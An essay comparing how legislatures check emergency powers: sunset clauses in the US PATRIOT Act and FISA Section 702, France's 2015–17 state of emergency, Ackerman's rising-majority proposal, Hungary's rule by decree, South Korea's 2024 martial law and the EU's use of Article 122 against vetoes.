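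Under Lee's rule, the border emergency would have ended on 17 March 2019, because its 41 supporters in the Senate could not have passed a resolution approving it. Under the existing Act, it stayed in force for another 22 months despite the same opposition in the Senate. Some Republican senators might have voted differently if their votes had decided the outcome, but the Democratic House would almost certainly have refused approval anyway.

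Calls for reform continued in late 2026. In *Seven Solutions to Rein In Abuses of Executive Power*, Weiser (2026) urged Congress to put stronger checks on the presidency. A month later, Somin (2026), a law professor who helped bring the tariff case, argued in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* that Congress had an opportunity to start. But a reform bill needs either the president's signature or the same two-thirds majorities as a resolution to end an emergency, and Diamond expects Trump to veto one. Gerald Ford signed the original Act in 1976, though it then allowed a simple majority of Congress to overrule him.

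## Sunset clauses in practice: the USA PATRIOT Act and the French state of emergency

Legislatures had already written sunset clauses into many anti-terrorism laws before the American reformers proposed them in 2019. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the French state of emergency of 2015 to 2017 show what happens when a legislature, instead of a president, must renew the powers.

### How a sunset clause is supposed to work

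A sunset clause reverses the default for ordinary laws, which stay in force until repealed. Repealing a law in the United States takes a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the signature of a president who may not want to lose the power. When a power has an expiry date, its supporters need the same votes and signature to renew it. Forty-one senators, who are too few to repeal a law, may therefore be able to block its renewal.

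The renewal procedure determines how far the burden moves. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* explains that in Britain a minister can renew a temporary terrorism power by order, under either the affirmative or the negative procedure. The affirmative procedure requires both Houses of Parliament to approve the order. Under the negative procedure, the order takes effect unless one House objects, which returns the burden to the opponents.

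The second vote should also be better informed than the first. Legislatures often pass emergency laws within days, when nobody knows how large the danger is. By the expiry date, members should be able to see how officials have used the powers and whether those powers helped. Kouroutakis (2020), in *The Virtues of Sunset Clauses*, compares a sunset clause to an alarm clock that gives people a reason to act.

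A sunset clause also makes a harsh law easier to pass, because doubtful legislators can tell themselves it will end. *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (McGarrity, Gulati and Williams, 2013) reports that critics in the Australian debate call this a "spoonful of sugar". Berman (2013) argues in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* that legislators who insist on an expiry date help to pass laws that might otherwise have failed. Because the US Congress then renews those laws, in her view, this insistence helps to entrench the overreaction it was supposed to limit.

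### The PATRIOT Act

Congress passed the PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, by 357 votes to 66 in the House and 98 to 1 in the Senate. Much of it was permanent from the start, including a power to search a home and tell the owner later. Section 224 set an expiry date of 31 December 2005 for 16 surveillance provisions. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) criticises section 224's wording, which lists the sections that remain in force and leaves readers to work out which ones expire.

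The first renewal caused a real fight. On 16 December 2005 the New York Times revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been monitoring Americans' international calls without warrants, outside the Act altogether. The same day, senators blocked the renewal bill. Congress gained time with two short extensions, and in March 2006 it made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent, with some added safeguards. It set a new expiry date, the end of 2009, for the other two and for a related power from 2004:

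- **Roving wiretaps** (section 206) let agents follow a suspect from phone to phone under a single court order.
- **Business records** (section 215) let them obtain "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation, again with a court order.
- **The "lone wolf" power** of 2004 let them monitor a foreigner suspected of terrorism who had no known link to any group.

Congress extended all three for two months in December 2009, then for a year, then for three months, and in May 2011 for four years. Many of the members who voted in 2011 did not know that the government had persuaded the secret court that supervises intelligence surveillance to read section 215 as allowing the NSA to collect records of most phone calls in the United States. The House Intelligence Committee had a classified summary of the programme but did not pass it on to the rest of the House that year.

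The public learned about the programme in June 2013 from documents leaked by the contractor Edward Snowden. An independent federal board then found no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference against a terrorist threat to the country. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorised the programme.

The three powers expired on 1 June 2015 because the Senate could not agree in time. A day later Congress restored them in the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* credits the expiry date with forcing Congress to legislate, and argues that without it the programme might have survived and the dispute might have continued. This is the best evidence for sunset clauses in the Act's history, and Berman wrote too early to consider it. But Congress had simply extended the powers at the four earlier deadlines. The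 fifth was different because of the leak, which a sunset clause cannot be relied on to produce.

The three powers lapsed again on 15 March 2020. Both chambers passed versions of a renewal, but President Trump, who believed the FBI had misused surveillance law against his 2016 campaign, threatened a veto, and House leaders cancelled the final vote in May. Agents could still use the powers in investigations that had begun before the lapse, which softened its effect. The government had also said it had never used the lone wolf power, which Congress had repeatedly renewed.

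### Section 702

A larger surveillance power, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), lapsed in 2026. It authorized agencies to obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. The agencies also collected the messages of Americans in contact with those foreigners, and analysts could later search them. Congress passed the section in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025) treats these renewals as evidence that expiry dates cause Congress to deliberate.

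The 2024 renewal ran until 20 April 2026. When a longer extension failed, Congress postponed the expiry by ten days (Broadband Breakfast, *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline*, 2026), and later to 12 June. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 to renew the section until 2029, in a bill that also banned a central bank digital currency. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill.

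The argument was partly about whether agents should need a warrant to search Americans' messages. But Engadget's *Congress lets decades-old spying law lapse amid Trump's controversial DNI nomination* reports that Congress had been close to a three-year deal until Trump chose Bill Pulte, a political ally with no intelligence experience, to run the intelligence agencies temporarily. Democrats then withdrew their support. A last attempt to extend the section to 2 July needed two-thirds of the House and failed by 198 votes to 218, according to LEX 18's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*. Congress had not carefully reviewed the programme, but the expiry date gave it a chance to ask who would hold the power, which a permanent law would not have done.

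The lapse has changed little so far. The surveillance court approves the programme for a year at a time, and the law lets collection continue until the current approval ends on 17 March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* cites testimony by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, that collection had not fallen substantially. This grace period prevents a dispute in Congress from suddenly ending collection, but it removes most of the pressure an expiry date is supposed to create.

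The government has asked Congress to restore Section 702 of FISA, and some senators want to attach it to a must-pass bill. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* covered a letter from more than two dozen advocacy groups, who object that this would prevent an open debate. Early in December, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reported that as of 18 November Congress had not decided whether to include it in the annual defence bill.

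### France, 2015–2017

The French law on states of emergency dates from April 1955, during the war in Algeria. The government can declare an emergency by decree when serious breaches of public order create an imminent danger, or when there is a public disaster. The emergency lasts 12 days, and only a statute that sets an end date can extend it. The law therefore has the default rule that American reformers wanted, with a much shorter first period.

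President François Hollande declared an emergency on the night of 13 November 2015, during attacks that killed 130 people in and around Paris. Police could now search homes by day or night without a judge's warrant. The interior minister could confine people to their homes for up to 12 hours a day if there were serious reasons to think their behaviour threatened security and public order. Prefects, who represent the government in each department, could ban gatherings and keep individuals out of an area.

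Parliament extended the emergency six times. The Senate approved each extension by a large margin, and the 577-member National Assembly voted as follows.

| Date | Extension | For–against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | 3 months | 551–6 | 98.9% |
| February 2016 | 3 months | 212–31 | 87.2% |
| May 2016 | 2 months | 46–20 | 69.7% |
| July 2016 | 6 months | 489–26 | 95.0% |
| December 2016 | To 15 July 2017 | 288–32 | 90.0% |
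| July 2017 | To 1 November 2017 | 137–13 | 91.3% |

By May 2016, support and attendance in parliament were both falling. The government gave up the search power in that month's extension, and on the morning of 14 July Hollande said he would let the emergency end later in the month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Parliament restored the search power and extended the emergency by six months. The government justified the December extension partly by the need to protect the 2017 elections. The last extension gave the new president, Emmanuel Macron, time to pass a replacement law.

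Police carried out more than 4,000 searches over the two years, most of them in the first three months. Those early searches turned up hundreds of weapons and many drugs but led to only a handful of terrorism investigations. In July 2016 a parliamentary inquiry into the attacks concluded that the emergency had had a limited effect on security and that this effect had soon faded. Some of the searches may still have disrupted plots that nobody discovered.

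The authorities also used the powers against people with no connection to terrorism. Before the Paris climate conference in late 2015, the interior minister put at least 24 environmental activists under house arrest. The Council of State, France's highest administrative court, accepted this in December, holding that the reason for a house arrest did not have to match the danger that had caused the emergency, and that police were too stretched to handle violent protests as well. Between November 2015 and May 2017, Amnesty International counted 155 orders banning public assemblies and 639 barring individuals from them. Of the orders against individuals, 574 concerned protests against a labour law.

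The Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes, did remove some powers. In June 2017 it struck down the provision that prefects had used for 19 months to keep protesters away, but it delayed the effect by five weeks.

### From emergency power to ordinary law

The state of emergency ended on 1 November 2017, two days after Macron signed a law on internal security and terrorism. The Assembly had backed the bill by 415 votes to 127. The law turned four emergency powers into ordinary ones. Prefects could set up security zones and close places of worship, the interior minister could confine a suspect to a municipality, and police could search homes to prevent terrorism. These powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them to July 2021 and then made them permanent.

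Both countries normalised emergency powers, Congress by deleting expiry dates from the PATRIOT Act in 2006. The French parliament copied powers from emergency law into ordinary law, where the government could use them without declaring an emergency or returning to parliament every few months for a vote.

Macron's government argued that France could not safely leave the emergency any other way, and the new powers were milder than the old ones. A judge must approve each search. Suspects must stay within an area at least as large as a municipality, rather than at home. The measures may be used only to prevent terrorism, so the government could not have used them in the same way against the climate activists. But milder powers attract less attention, and parliament is not required to review them again.

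### Whether the second vote is a real review

A power may still be necessary when it comes up for renewal, so renewing it doesn't in itself mean the sunset clause failed. Molloy and colleagues quote the political scientist John Finn, who thinks sunset clauses should be judged by the information and debate they produce, not by how many laws they end. Finn also found that anti-terrorism laws almost never expire.

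British renewal debates do badly by that standard. In 2003 the House of Lords considered whether to keep a power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely. Four people spoke, including the minister proposing the renewal, by the University of Birmingham's count. In 2006 only 13 members of the Commons attended the first debate on renewing control orders, which restricted suspects' movements. In 2016 a Commons committee spent 32 minutes on whether to keep the successor to control orders for another five years. The full House then approved the renewal without debate, according to PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016).

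Members also complain that they lack information. In 2009 the Lords debated whether to keep letting police hold terrorism suspects for 28 days without charge. Baroness Neville-Jones said she could not support "a change with real potential implications for security" after so short and uninformed a debate. Under a sunset clause, a lack of information should count against renewing the power, because its supporters have to make the case for it. But Neville-Jones treated the existing power as the safe option and its expiry as the change, and many legislators probably do the same.

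Berman gives two reasons why Congress behaves this way. Supporters of sunset clauses wrongly assume that conditions for a review will have improved by the expiry date, and they underestimate how far the president dominates counter-terrorism policy. His officials hold most of the information. In the section 702 debate, an opinion article in Homeland Security Newswire, *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, complains that the administration claims near-perfect compliance while keeping a critical court ruling secret.

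In a summary of their article *Snoozing Democracy*, Kouroutakis and Ranchordas call renewal without evaluation "democracy's snooze button". They would keep sunset clauses but add a strict definition of an emergency, a period matched to the length of the crisis, and an evaluation, preferably by an independent commission that publishes its results. However, independent reviewers can only inform the vote on renewal. Australian law required an official monitor to report on the intelligence agency's questioning and detention powers before they expired, but AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016) still predicted that the decision whether to continue them would be political.

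Some powers do expire. The American Sedition Act of 1798, which made certain criticisms of the government a crime, ended on the last day of John Adams's presidency, as Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* recounts. Britain's 28-day detention power lapsed in January 2011, when Neville-Jones was security minister, because a new government chose not to renew it. A change of government can bring in people who never staked their reputations on the power, which may do more than the passage of time to make a second vote a fresh judgment.

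### Ackerman's rising thresholds

If majorities renew emergency powers almost by habit, one remedy is to require a larger majority for each renewal. The American legal scholar Ackerman (2004) proposed this "supermajoritarian escalator" in *The Emergency Constitution*. He designed it for terrorist attacks, which in his view cause panic without threatening the survival of the state. He argues that the government needs extra powers to reassure people and prevent a second attack, but only temporarily.

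Under his plan, the executive could act alone for a week if the legislature was sitting and for two weeks at most if it was not. A simple majority could then approve the emergency for two or three months. Each later renewal would last two months, and the required majority would rise from 60% to 70% and then to 80%, where it would stay. In a chamber of 100 where everybody votes and a tie fails, the numbers are:

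| Vote | Votes needed | Votes that can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| First approval | 51 | 50 |
| First renewal | 60 | 41 |
| Second renewal | 70 | 31 |
| Third and later renewals | 80 | 21 |

If the first approval lasted two months, the 80% rule would apply six months after that approval. A vote of 79 to 21 in favor of renewal would then end the emergency, whereas under the US National Emergencies Act a minority can keep an emergency in force.

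Ackerman expects the rule to affect behaviour well before a vote fails. A president who knows he will soon need the opposition has a reason to use his powers with restraint. Legislators who are afraid of looking weak can vote yes at first, when their votes make no difference, and refuse later. But the rule also gives the executive a stronger motive to hide its mistakes. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees, with immediate access to all documents.

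Ackerman prefers this to an absolute limit. Poland's constitution, for example, allows an emergency to last 90 days and to be extended once for 60 days, after which it must end regardless of the circumstances. Ackerman thinks a government still facing a real danger on the last day would be tempted to break the law.

One objection is that no majority should be able to authorise some of these measures. Ackerman would let the government detain people on suspicion, with compensation for the innocent. David Cole, another American law professor, replied in *The Priority of Morality* (2004) that the state should not lock anyone up without individual grounds, and that Ackerman underestimated the courts. A high threshold also lets a small party demand unrelated concessions for its votes, or end emergency powers that are still needed.

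The French votes suggest a different weakness in Ackerman's rule, which is that it does little while nearly everyone agrees. If each vote had faced the next step on his scale, counted as a share of votes cast, five of the six would have passed easily. Only the extension of May 2016 would have failed, by a single vote. This is only an illustration, because more members would surely have turned up if the result had been in doubt. The rule would also have allowed France to declare a new emergency after the Nice attack in July 2016. Ackerman would lower the threshold again by one step for every two months without an emergency, so the new declaration would have needed 70%, and the actual vote that month was 95% in favour.

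### Section 37 of South Africa's constitution

South Africa adopted a simpler version of this rule in 1996, after repeated states of emergency under apartheid. Section 37 of its constitution limits a declared emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of all the Assembly's members, and each later one needs 60%. The Assembly must hold a public debate before each vote, and courts can rule on whether the emergency is valid. The section also forbids emergency laws that indemnify the state or its officials for unlawful acts, as the apartheid parliament had repeatedly done.

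Ackerman welcomed the provision as a breakthrough but thought 60% was too low. In 1999 the African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats, more than the 240 it needed to renew an emergency indefinitely by itself. It has held 159 since the 2024 election, so it would now need other parties' votes even for the first extension.

No South African government has yet declared an emergency under section 37. When Covid-19 arrived in March 2020, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which let it impose curfews and close businesses. A minister could extend the declaration a month at a time without a vote in parliament, and she did so for two years.

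## Parliament as the check: Hungary since 2020 and South Korea in 2024

Hungary and South Korea, unlike South Africa, have tested their rules for letting parliament end an emergency. Hungary's parliament kept emergencies going for most of the six years from 2020, while South Korea's voted one down in under three hours in December 2024.

Hungary had the stricter rule on paper. Its emergency decrees expired unless parliament agreed to extend them. Martial law in South Korea had no expiry date and continued until a majority of all legislators voted to end it.

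### Hungary's Covid emergency

Hungary's 2011 constitution let the government declare a "state of danger" after a natural disaster or an industrial accident. The government could then issue decrees that suspended acts of parliament or departed from them. Each decree lapsed after 15 days unless parliament authorised an extension.

Viktor Orbán's government declared a state of danger over Covid-19 on 11 March 2020. On 30 March parliament passed an act, by 137 votes to 53, that authorised the government in advance to extend its emergency decrees for as long as the emergency lasted. The act had no end date, although opposition parties had asked for a 90-day limit. The government would decide when to declare the emergency over. The act also suspended by-elections and referendums, and introduced prison terms of up to five years for spreading false claims that hindered the response to the epidemic.

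The 15-day rule had required the government to keep coming back to parliament for votes, and parliament gave up that protection in a single vote.

The government said it needed the act because the epidemic might stop parliament from meeting. Ministers also pointed out that parliament could withdraw the authorisation at any time and that the Constitutional Court was still working. But some decrees had little to do with the virus. In April 2020 one turned the site of a Samsung battery factory in Göd, a town run by the opposition, into a special economic zone. The factory's local business tax then went to the county assembly, which Orbán's party, Fidesz, controlled. The government presented this as a way to protect investment and jobs.

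In June 2020 parliament repealed the March act and the state of danger ended. Ministers said that critics who had warned of a dictatorship owed Hungary an apology. The same day, parliament passed another act letting the government declare a "state of medical crisis" for six months at a time, on the advice of the chief medical officer. The act gave the government wide powers to restrict everyday life without a vote in parliament, and Hungarian rights groups called the repeal an illusion.

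The government declared a new state of danger that November. This time parliament set end dates on its authorisations, but it kept renewing them until the middle of 2022. In February 2022, after teachers held a warning strike over pay, the government issued a Covid decree that set how much teaching and childcare schools had to provide during a strike. The unions said the required level was so high that a strike would have hardly any effect.

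### An emergency over a war next door

On 24 May 2022, shortly before the Covid emergency was due to expire, Hungary's parliament amended the constitution to also allow a state of danger in response to an armed conflict, war or humanitarian disaster in a neighbouring country. Orbán declared one over the war in Ukraine the same day. The opposition objected that he wanted it so that he could avoid consulting parliament on important decisions (Interfax-Ukraine, *Magyar cancels state of emergency in Hungary*, 2026).

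An earlier amendment, passed in December 2020, took effect in November 2022. It widened the grounds further to cover a "serious event" that endangers life and property, with natural disasters and industrial accidents as examples. It also added an apparently strong safeguard by limiting a state of danger to 30 days unless two-thirds of the members present voted to extend it. Parliament then extended the emergency about every six months until 2026.

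*Hungary ends state of emergency imposed during pandemic, Ukraine war* (Dayanc, 2026) cites local media reports that the government issued more than 170 decrees in connection with the war. The stated aim was to let ministers respond quickly and effectively to new problems. Topky.sk's *Stav núdze sa v Maďarsku skončil, časť opatrení zakotvili do legislatívy* cites the Hungarian news site Telex, which found several decrees hard or almost impossible to justify by the war. Emergency measures in force in 2026 included delayed loan repayments for farmers hit by frost, drought or African swine fever. Others, such as limits on fuel prices and shops' profit margins, had a more plausible link to the war, which had pushed up energy prices.

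### Why a two-thirds rule restrained so little

Fidesz and its small ally won 133 of the 199 seats in 2018 and 135 in 2022, just over two-thirds each time. A government normally needs some opposition votes to meet a two-thirds rule, but Orbán had enough without them.

Hungary's government also depends on its parliamentary majority, so the same leaders asked for extensions and led the members who granted them. Any of those members who voted no would have opposed their own party. The members also approved the emergency as a whole, for months at a time, and did not have to vote on each decree.

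Ackerman's rising thresholds protect a minority only if changing them is harder than meeting them. In Hungary's parliament of 199, his second renewal would need 70%, or 140 votes, five more than Orbán's side had. But Orbán's side could amend the constitution with 133 votes, so it could have removed the higher threshold as easily as it added war in a neighbouring country to the grounds for an emergency.

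The emergency reduced scrutiny of the government more than it increased the government's power, since the same majority could already pass any law it liked. Decrees were quicker than legislation, and they let the government avoid a public debate in which the opposition could ask questions and journalists could read a bill before it became law.

The government's defence has some weight. Voters had given Fidesz its two-thirds majority in parliament, most recently in April 2022, after two years of emergency rule, and Orbán did not use the emergency to stay in office after he lost to Péter Magyar's Tisza party on 12 April 2026. However, an election every four years is a slow way to end an emergency, and a fair election depends partly on the scrutiny that rule by decree avoids.

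### After the 2026 election

The emergency ended on 14 May 2026, when Magyar announced that Hungary was "returning to normality". Tisza had criticised the emergency measures, but Topky.sk reports that after winning the election, Magyar asked the outgoing government to extend the emergency to 31 May to give him time to change the laws that depended on it. Instead, on 9 May, the new parliament made some of the decrees permanent, including help for farmers and limits on fuel prices and profit margins. Kurir's *MAĐAR UKINUO VANREDNO STANJE KOJE JE UVELA ORBANOVA VLADA!* adds that some wider police powers were kept in ordinary law, but does not specify them. France also made part of its emergency regime ordinary law in 2017.

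Hungary's change of government ended the emergency that Magyar, the new prime minister, had campaigned against, but another is still in force. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) reports that his government has extended the "state of crisis caused by mass migration", which dates from 2016, until 31 December. The organisation says that the conditions for it no longer exist. The government can extend it by decree, without a vote in parliament.

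### South Korea's Article 77

Umeda (2024), in *FALQs*, sets out the South Korean rules. Under Article 77 of the 1987 constitution, the president may proclaim martial law in a war, an armed conflict or a "similar national emergency" that requires military force. In its stronger form, martial law can allow searches and arrests without a warrant and restrict speech, the press and public meetings. The president must discuss the proclamation with the cabinet beforehand and notify the National Assembly without delay. If a majority of all the Assembly's members, at least 151 of 300, asks the president to lift martial law, the president must do so.

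South Korea's president both declares the emergency and holds the emergency powers, as under Article 48 in Weimar, and neither expires automatically. But he cannot dissolve the Assembly, as Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag to defeat its right to revoke his decrees. Article 77 lets martial law affect "the powers of the Executive and the Judiciary", in the translation published by the Asia Pacific Forum, and does not list the legislature's powers. The Martial Law Act protects legislators from arrest unless the police catch them committing a crime.

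These protections had failed before. The previous constitution had almost the same rule about lifting martial law, and legislators agreed to meet on 20 May 1980 to use it. General Chun Doo-hwan's soldiers shut them out of the building, and he became president that year. In 2017 military intelligence officers drafted a plan for martial law that included arresting legislators so that the Assembly would lack the votes to end it. The defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, consulted that plan when he drafted the martial law decree of 2024.

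### The night of 3 December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol was a conservative whose opponents controlled the Assembly. The Democratic Party alone held 170 seats, according to Asia News Network's *Constitutional Court dismisses impeachment of South Korean PM Han Duck-soo* (2025). During his presidency the Assembly had proposed 22 motions to impeach officials, and it was about to cut his budget. There was no war or serious unrest.

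| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22:17 | Yoon meets some of his ministers for about five minutes. |
| 22:27 | He declares martial law on live television and accuses the opposition of "anti-state activities". |
| 22:48 | The army first asks for clearance to fly helicopters through the restricted airspace over Seoul. The command responsible refuses several times because it does not know the purpose. |
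| 23:04 | Police have blocked every entrance to the Assembly. |
| 23:25 | The martial law commander bans all political activity, including the Assembly's, and puts the media under military control. |
| 23:31 | The helicopters get clearance. |
| 23:57 | Special forces reach the main building, where staff have piled up furniture to keep them out. |
| 00:36 | Soldiers break windows and climb in. |
| 00:48 | The speaker opens an emergency session. |
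| 00:50 | Around this time, Yoon and Kim order commanders to break into the chamber and drag the legislators out. |
| 01:02 | The Assembly votes 190 to 0 to lift martial law. |
| 01:11 | The soldiers begin to leave. |
| 04:26 | Yoon announces that he will lift martial law, and the cabinet approves this four minutes later. |

The Assembly nearly failed to hold the vote. The speaker, Woo Won-shik, and the Democratic leader, Lee Jae Myung, each climbed a fence to get in. Lee livestreamed his journey and asked citizens to come and help, and many did. Of the 190 members who voted, 172 came from the opposition and 18 from Yoon's own party. If 40 fewer members had been present, the motion would have failed even with unanimous support.

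Yoon then took almost three and a half hours to comply, because Article 77 sets no deadline. The Martial Law Act also requires a cabinet meeting before the president can lift martial law, as The Asia Business Daily's *National Assembly Approves 'Martial Law Lift Proposal'* explained that night. Members stayed in the chamber until nearly six in the morning, when they received confirmation that martial law was over.

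### Yoon's removal and the trials

The Assembly first tried to impeach Yoon on 7 December. His party boycotted the vote, and only 195 members took part when the motion needed 200 in favour. A week later the Assembly impeached him with 204 votes, which suspended him from office.

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon on 4 April 2025, by eight votes to none. It first rejected his argument that martial law was too political for judges to review. American courts often accept that argument about emergencies, but the Korean judges examined whether a crisis had existed and found that none had. Yoon claimed he had only meant to warn the public about the opposition's conduct. Hong, in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, quotes the court's reply that martial law requires "an actual crisis that cannot be managed by police power alone". The judges agreed that the opposition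 had used its powers unusually aggressively, but said Yoon should have responded by constitutional means, such as his right to send bills back to parliament.

The legal scholar Won (2025), in *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*, thinks this precedent may be the most important part of the case. Korean courts had condemned emergency decrees before, but only after the governments responsible had fallen. But the ruling came four months after the soldiers had withdrawn, so it played no part in stopping Yoon, though it can deter future presidents.

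The criminal cases have moved more slowly. On 19 February 2026 a district court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The presiding judge found that he had meant to paralyse the Assembly for a considerable time (Regan, Seo and Bae, *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence*, 2026). The court sentenced Kim to 30 years and four other former military and police officials to between three and 18 years. Yoon has appealed, maintaining that declaring martial law is not in itself an insurrection. Prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty. The appeal verdict is due on 26 January 2027 (The Korea Times, *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case*, 2026).

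One of Yoon's sentences became final on 9 July 2026, when the Supreme Court upheld seven years in prison, partly for using his security service to resist arrest and partly for failing to consult his full cabinet. Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports that he called 11 ministers to his office and, according to several of them, simply told them of his decision. He called nine others too late or not at all. The duty to consult did not restrain him that night because he did not need the ministers' agreement, but his breach of it contributed to his conviction.

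Yoon is also appealing a 30-year sentence over drone flights to North Korea in October 2024. The prosecution says he ordered them to raise tensions and so create grounds for martial law. His lawyers say the flights responded to the thousands of balloons carrying rubbish that the North had sent over the border. A crisis clause that requires a real danger offers little protection if the person who declares the emergency can cause that danger, as the prosecution says Yoon tried to do.

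### Which of the causes a drafter can write down

At least four things helped to defeat martial law in South Korea: the rule was clear, Yoon's opponents had a majority, enough of them reached the chamber, and many of the people he gave orders to refused or were slow to carry them out. A single night is too little evidence to tell how much each contributed.

The rule is the easiest of these to copy. It depends only on whether 151 members have voted to lift martial law, which anyone watching on television could count. The president has no right to refuse, whereas a US president can veto a resolution ending an emergency. The soldiers began to leave nine minutes after the vote, more than three hours before Yoon gave in, so the clarity of the rule may have mattered more to them than to him. A drafter could improve the rule by making martial law end automatically with the vote instead of obliging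 the president to lift it.

The events of 1980 show that the rule is not enough even with a hostile majority in the Assembly, which Chun faced once legislators had agreed to vote. But such a majority still mattered in 2024. Only 18 of the 108 members of Yoon's party voted to lift martial law. The other 90 did not necessarily support it, since the police kept some of them out and the party's leader in the Assembly had called members to party headquarters rather than to the Assembly. Still, the vote suggests that an Assembly controlled by Yoon's party might not have acted in time.

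Drafters can't control who wins elections, but they can specify whose consent emergency powers require. They can require votes from outside the declarer's own party, or set the threshold higher than any one party is likely to reach. West Germany's two-thirds rule of 1968 works this way as long as no party or alliance dominates both chambers. Such a threshold fails as a check when one party or alliance can meet it alone, as in Hungary. Explicitly requiring the opposition's consent is more reliable than setting a percentage, but the opposition could misuse this power in a real crisis, and a governing party might set up a tame opposition to satisfy the clause.

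Legislators got into the chamber partly by luck. Yoon made his declaration on a weekday evening, when many of them were in Seoul, and he sent too few soldiers too late. Article 77 also gave him a reason to try to keep them out. It requires a majority of all members to demand an end to martial law, so a legislator stuck behind a police line had the same effect as a vote for martial law. According to the translated verdict in *SPECIAL NOTE*, Yoon told a commander that the Assembly did not seem to have a quorum yet and that his men should break down the doors.

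Changing the default rule would remove this incentive. If martial law lapsed after two days unless the Assembly approved it, a president who blockaded the building would only be preventing the vote he needed. A similar default made no difference in Hungary because Orbán could always find the votes, but Yoon could not have found them. A clause can also let members meet elsewhere or vote remotely, though a government that controls the telephone and internet networks might stop that too.

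The reluctance of soldiers and officials is the hardest cause to write into a clause. The Constitutional Court said the Assembly was able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and the army and police carried out their duties passively. The head of the special forces, Kwak Jong-geun, would not issue live ammunition to individual soldiers and told them not to enter the chamber. A deputy director of the intelligence service refused to help arrest politicians. Some of the troops sent to seize the election commission's computers dawdled at motorway rest stops, and others ate noodles in a convenience store.

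South Korea's constitution requires the armed forces to remain politically neutral, but that did not stop the generals who planned the 2024 operation. The men who hesitated had grown up with the memory of Gwangju, where Chun's soldiers killed many protesters in May 1980, and had served in a democracy for most or all of their careers. Like the public trust that restrained Roman dictators, their reluctance took decades to form, and another country cannot adopt it by copying Article 77.

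A drafter can still make hesitation more likely. One way is to divide control over the means of force, so that no single order is enough. The refusal to clear the helicopters had this effect by accident. It delayed Yoon's special forces by 43 minutes, and without that delay they might have reached the chamber before most of the legislators did. Another way is to make subordinates personally liable for carrying out an unlawful emergency order. That night, Kim threatened to punish officers who disobeyed him. Officers who receive such an order in future will also know that a court sent the men who obeyed this one to prison, although some of those sentences could still change on appeal.

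## Article 122 of the European Union treaty: an emergency clause used to get round vetoes

In South Korea and the earlier cases, the emergency powers belonged to a single state, and the checks on them came from its own parliament, courts or officials. The European Union (EU) has 27 member states, each with a veto over foreign policy. In December 2025 most of them used an economic emergency clause to keep Russian money frozen without needing every member's consent.

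### A freeze that one government could end

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU froze about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's assets on its territory. Most of them are held by Euroclear, a Belgian company that stores and settles securities. The freeze was a sanction under the EU's Common Foreign and Security Policy, which requires unanimity. *Article 122 TFEU* (Kreilinger, 2025) explains that all 27 governments had to renew it every six months. If one refused, the freeze would expire and Russia could take its money back.

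This strict sunset clause kept governments from being stuck with a sanction they no longer supported, but it also let any government ask for something in return for its vote. Hungary had threatened to withhold its consent, according to Til Leichsenring and Julia Popp's *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

The threat became more serious in late 2025, when the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, wanted to make a "reparations loan". The EU would borrow the cash that had built up at Euroclear, lend it to Ukraine, and repay Euroclear only after Russia had paid reparations. Max Planck Society's *Frozen assets* points out that the plan depended on the assets staying frozen until then. The next renewal was due by the end of January 2026. If the EU had already lent the money, a single veto at any renewal would have left Euroclear owing Russia cash it no longer had.

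### What Article 122 allows

Article 122(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Council, in which ministers from the member governments vote, take measures "appropriate to the economic situation". The only example it gives is a severe difficulty in supplying certain products, notably energy. The Commission has to propose the measure, and the Council can then pass it by a qualified majority, which is at least 15 of the 27 states with at least 65% of the EU's population. The European Parliament, which normally makes laws jointly with the Council, has no vote.

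Article 122 lacks most of the features of a national emergency clause. Nobody has to declare an emergency, there is no time limit, and the article does not suspend the veto. The veto applies to foreign policy and Article 122 to economic policy, so a qualified majority can avoid the veto if it can describe a measure as economic.

On 12 December 2025, the Council of the European Union used Article 122 to get round vetoes. Its *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) bans any transfer of the Russian central bank's assets and stops courts in the EU from enforcing judgments that Russia wins over the ban. The existing sanctions remained in force. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *EU Fast-Tracks New Russia and Belarus Sanctions* (2025) that the new ban would keep the money frozen even if the sanctions ended.

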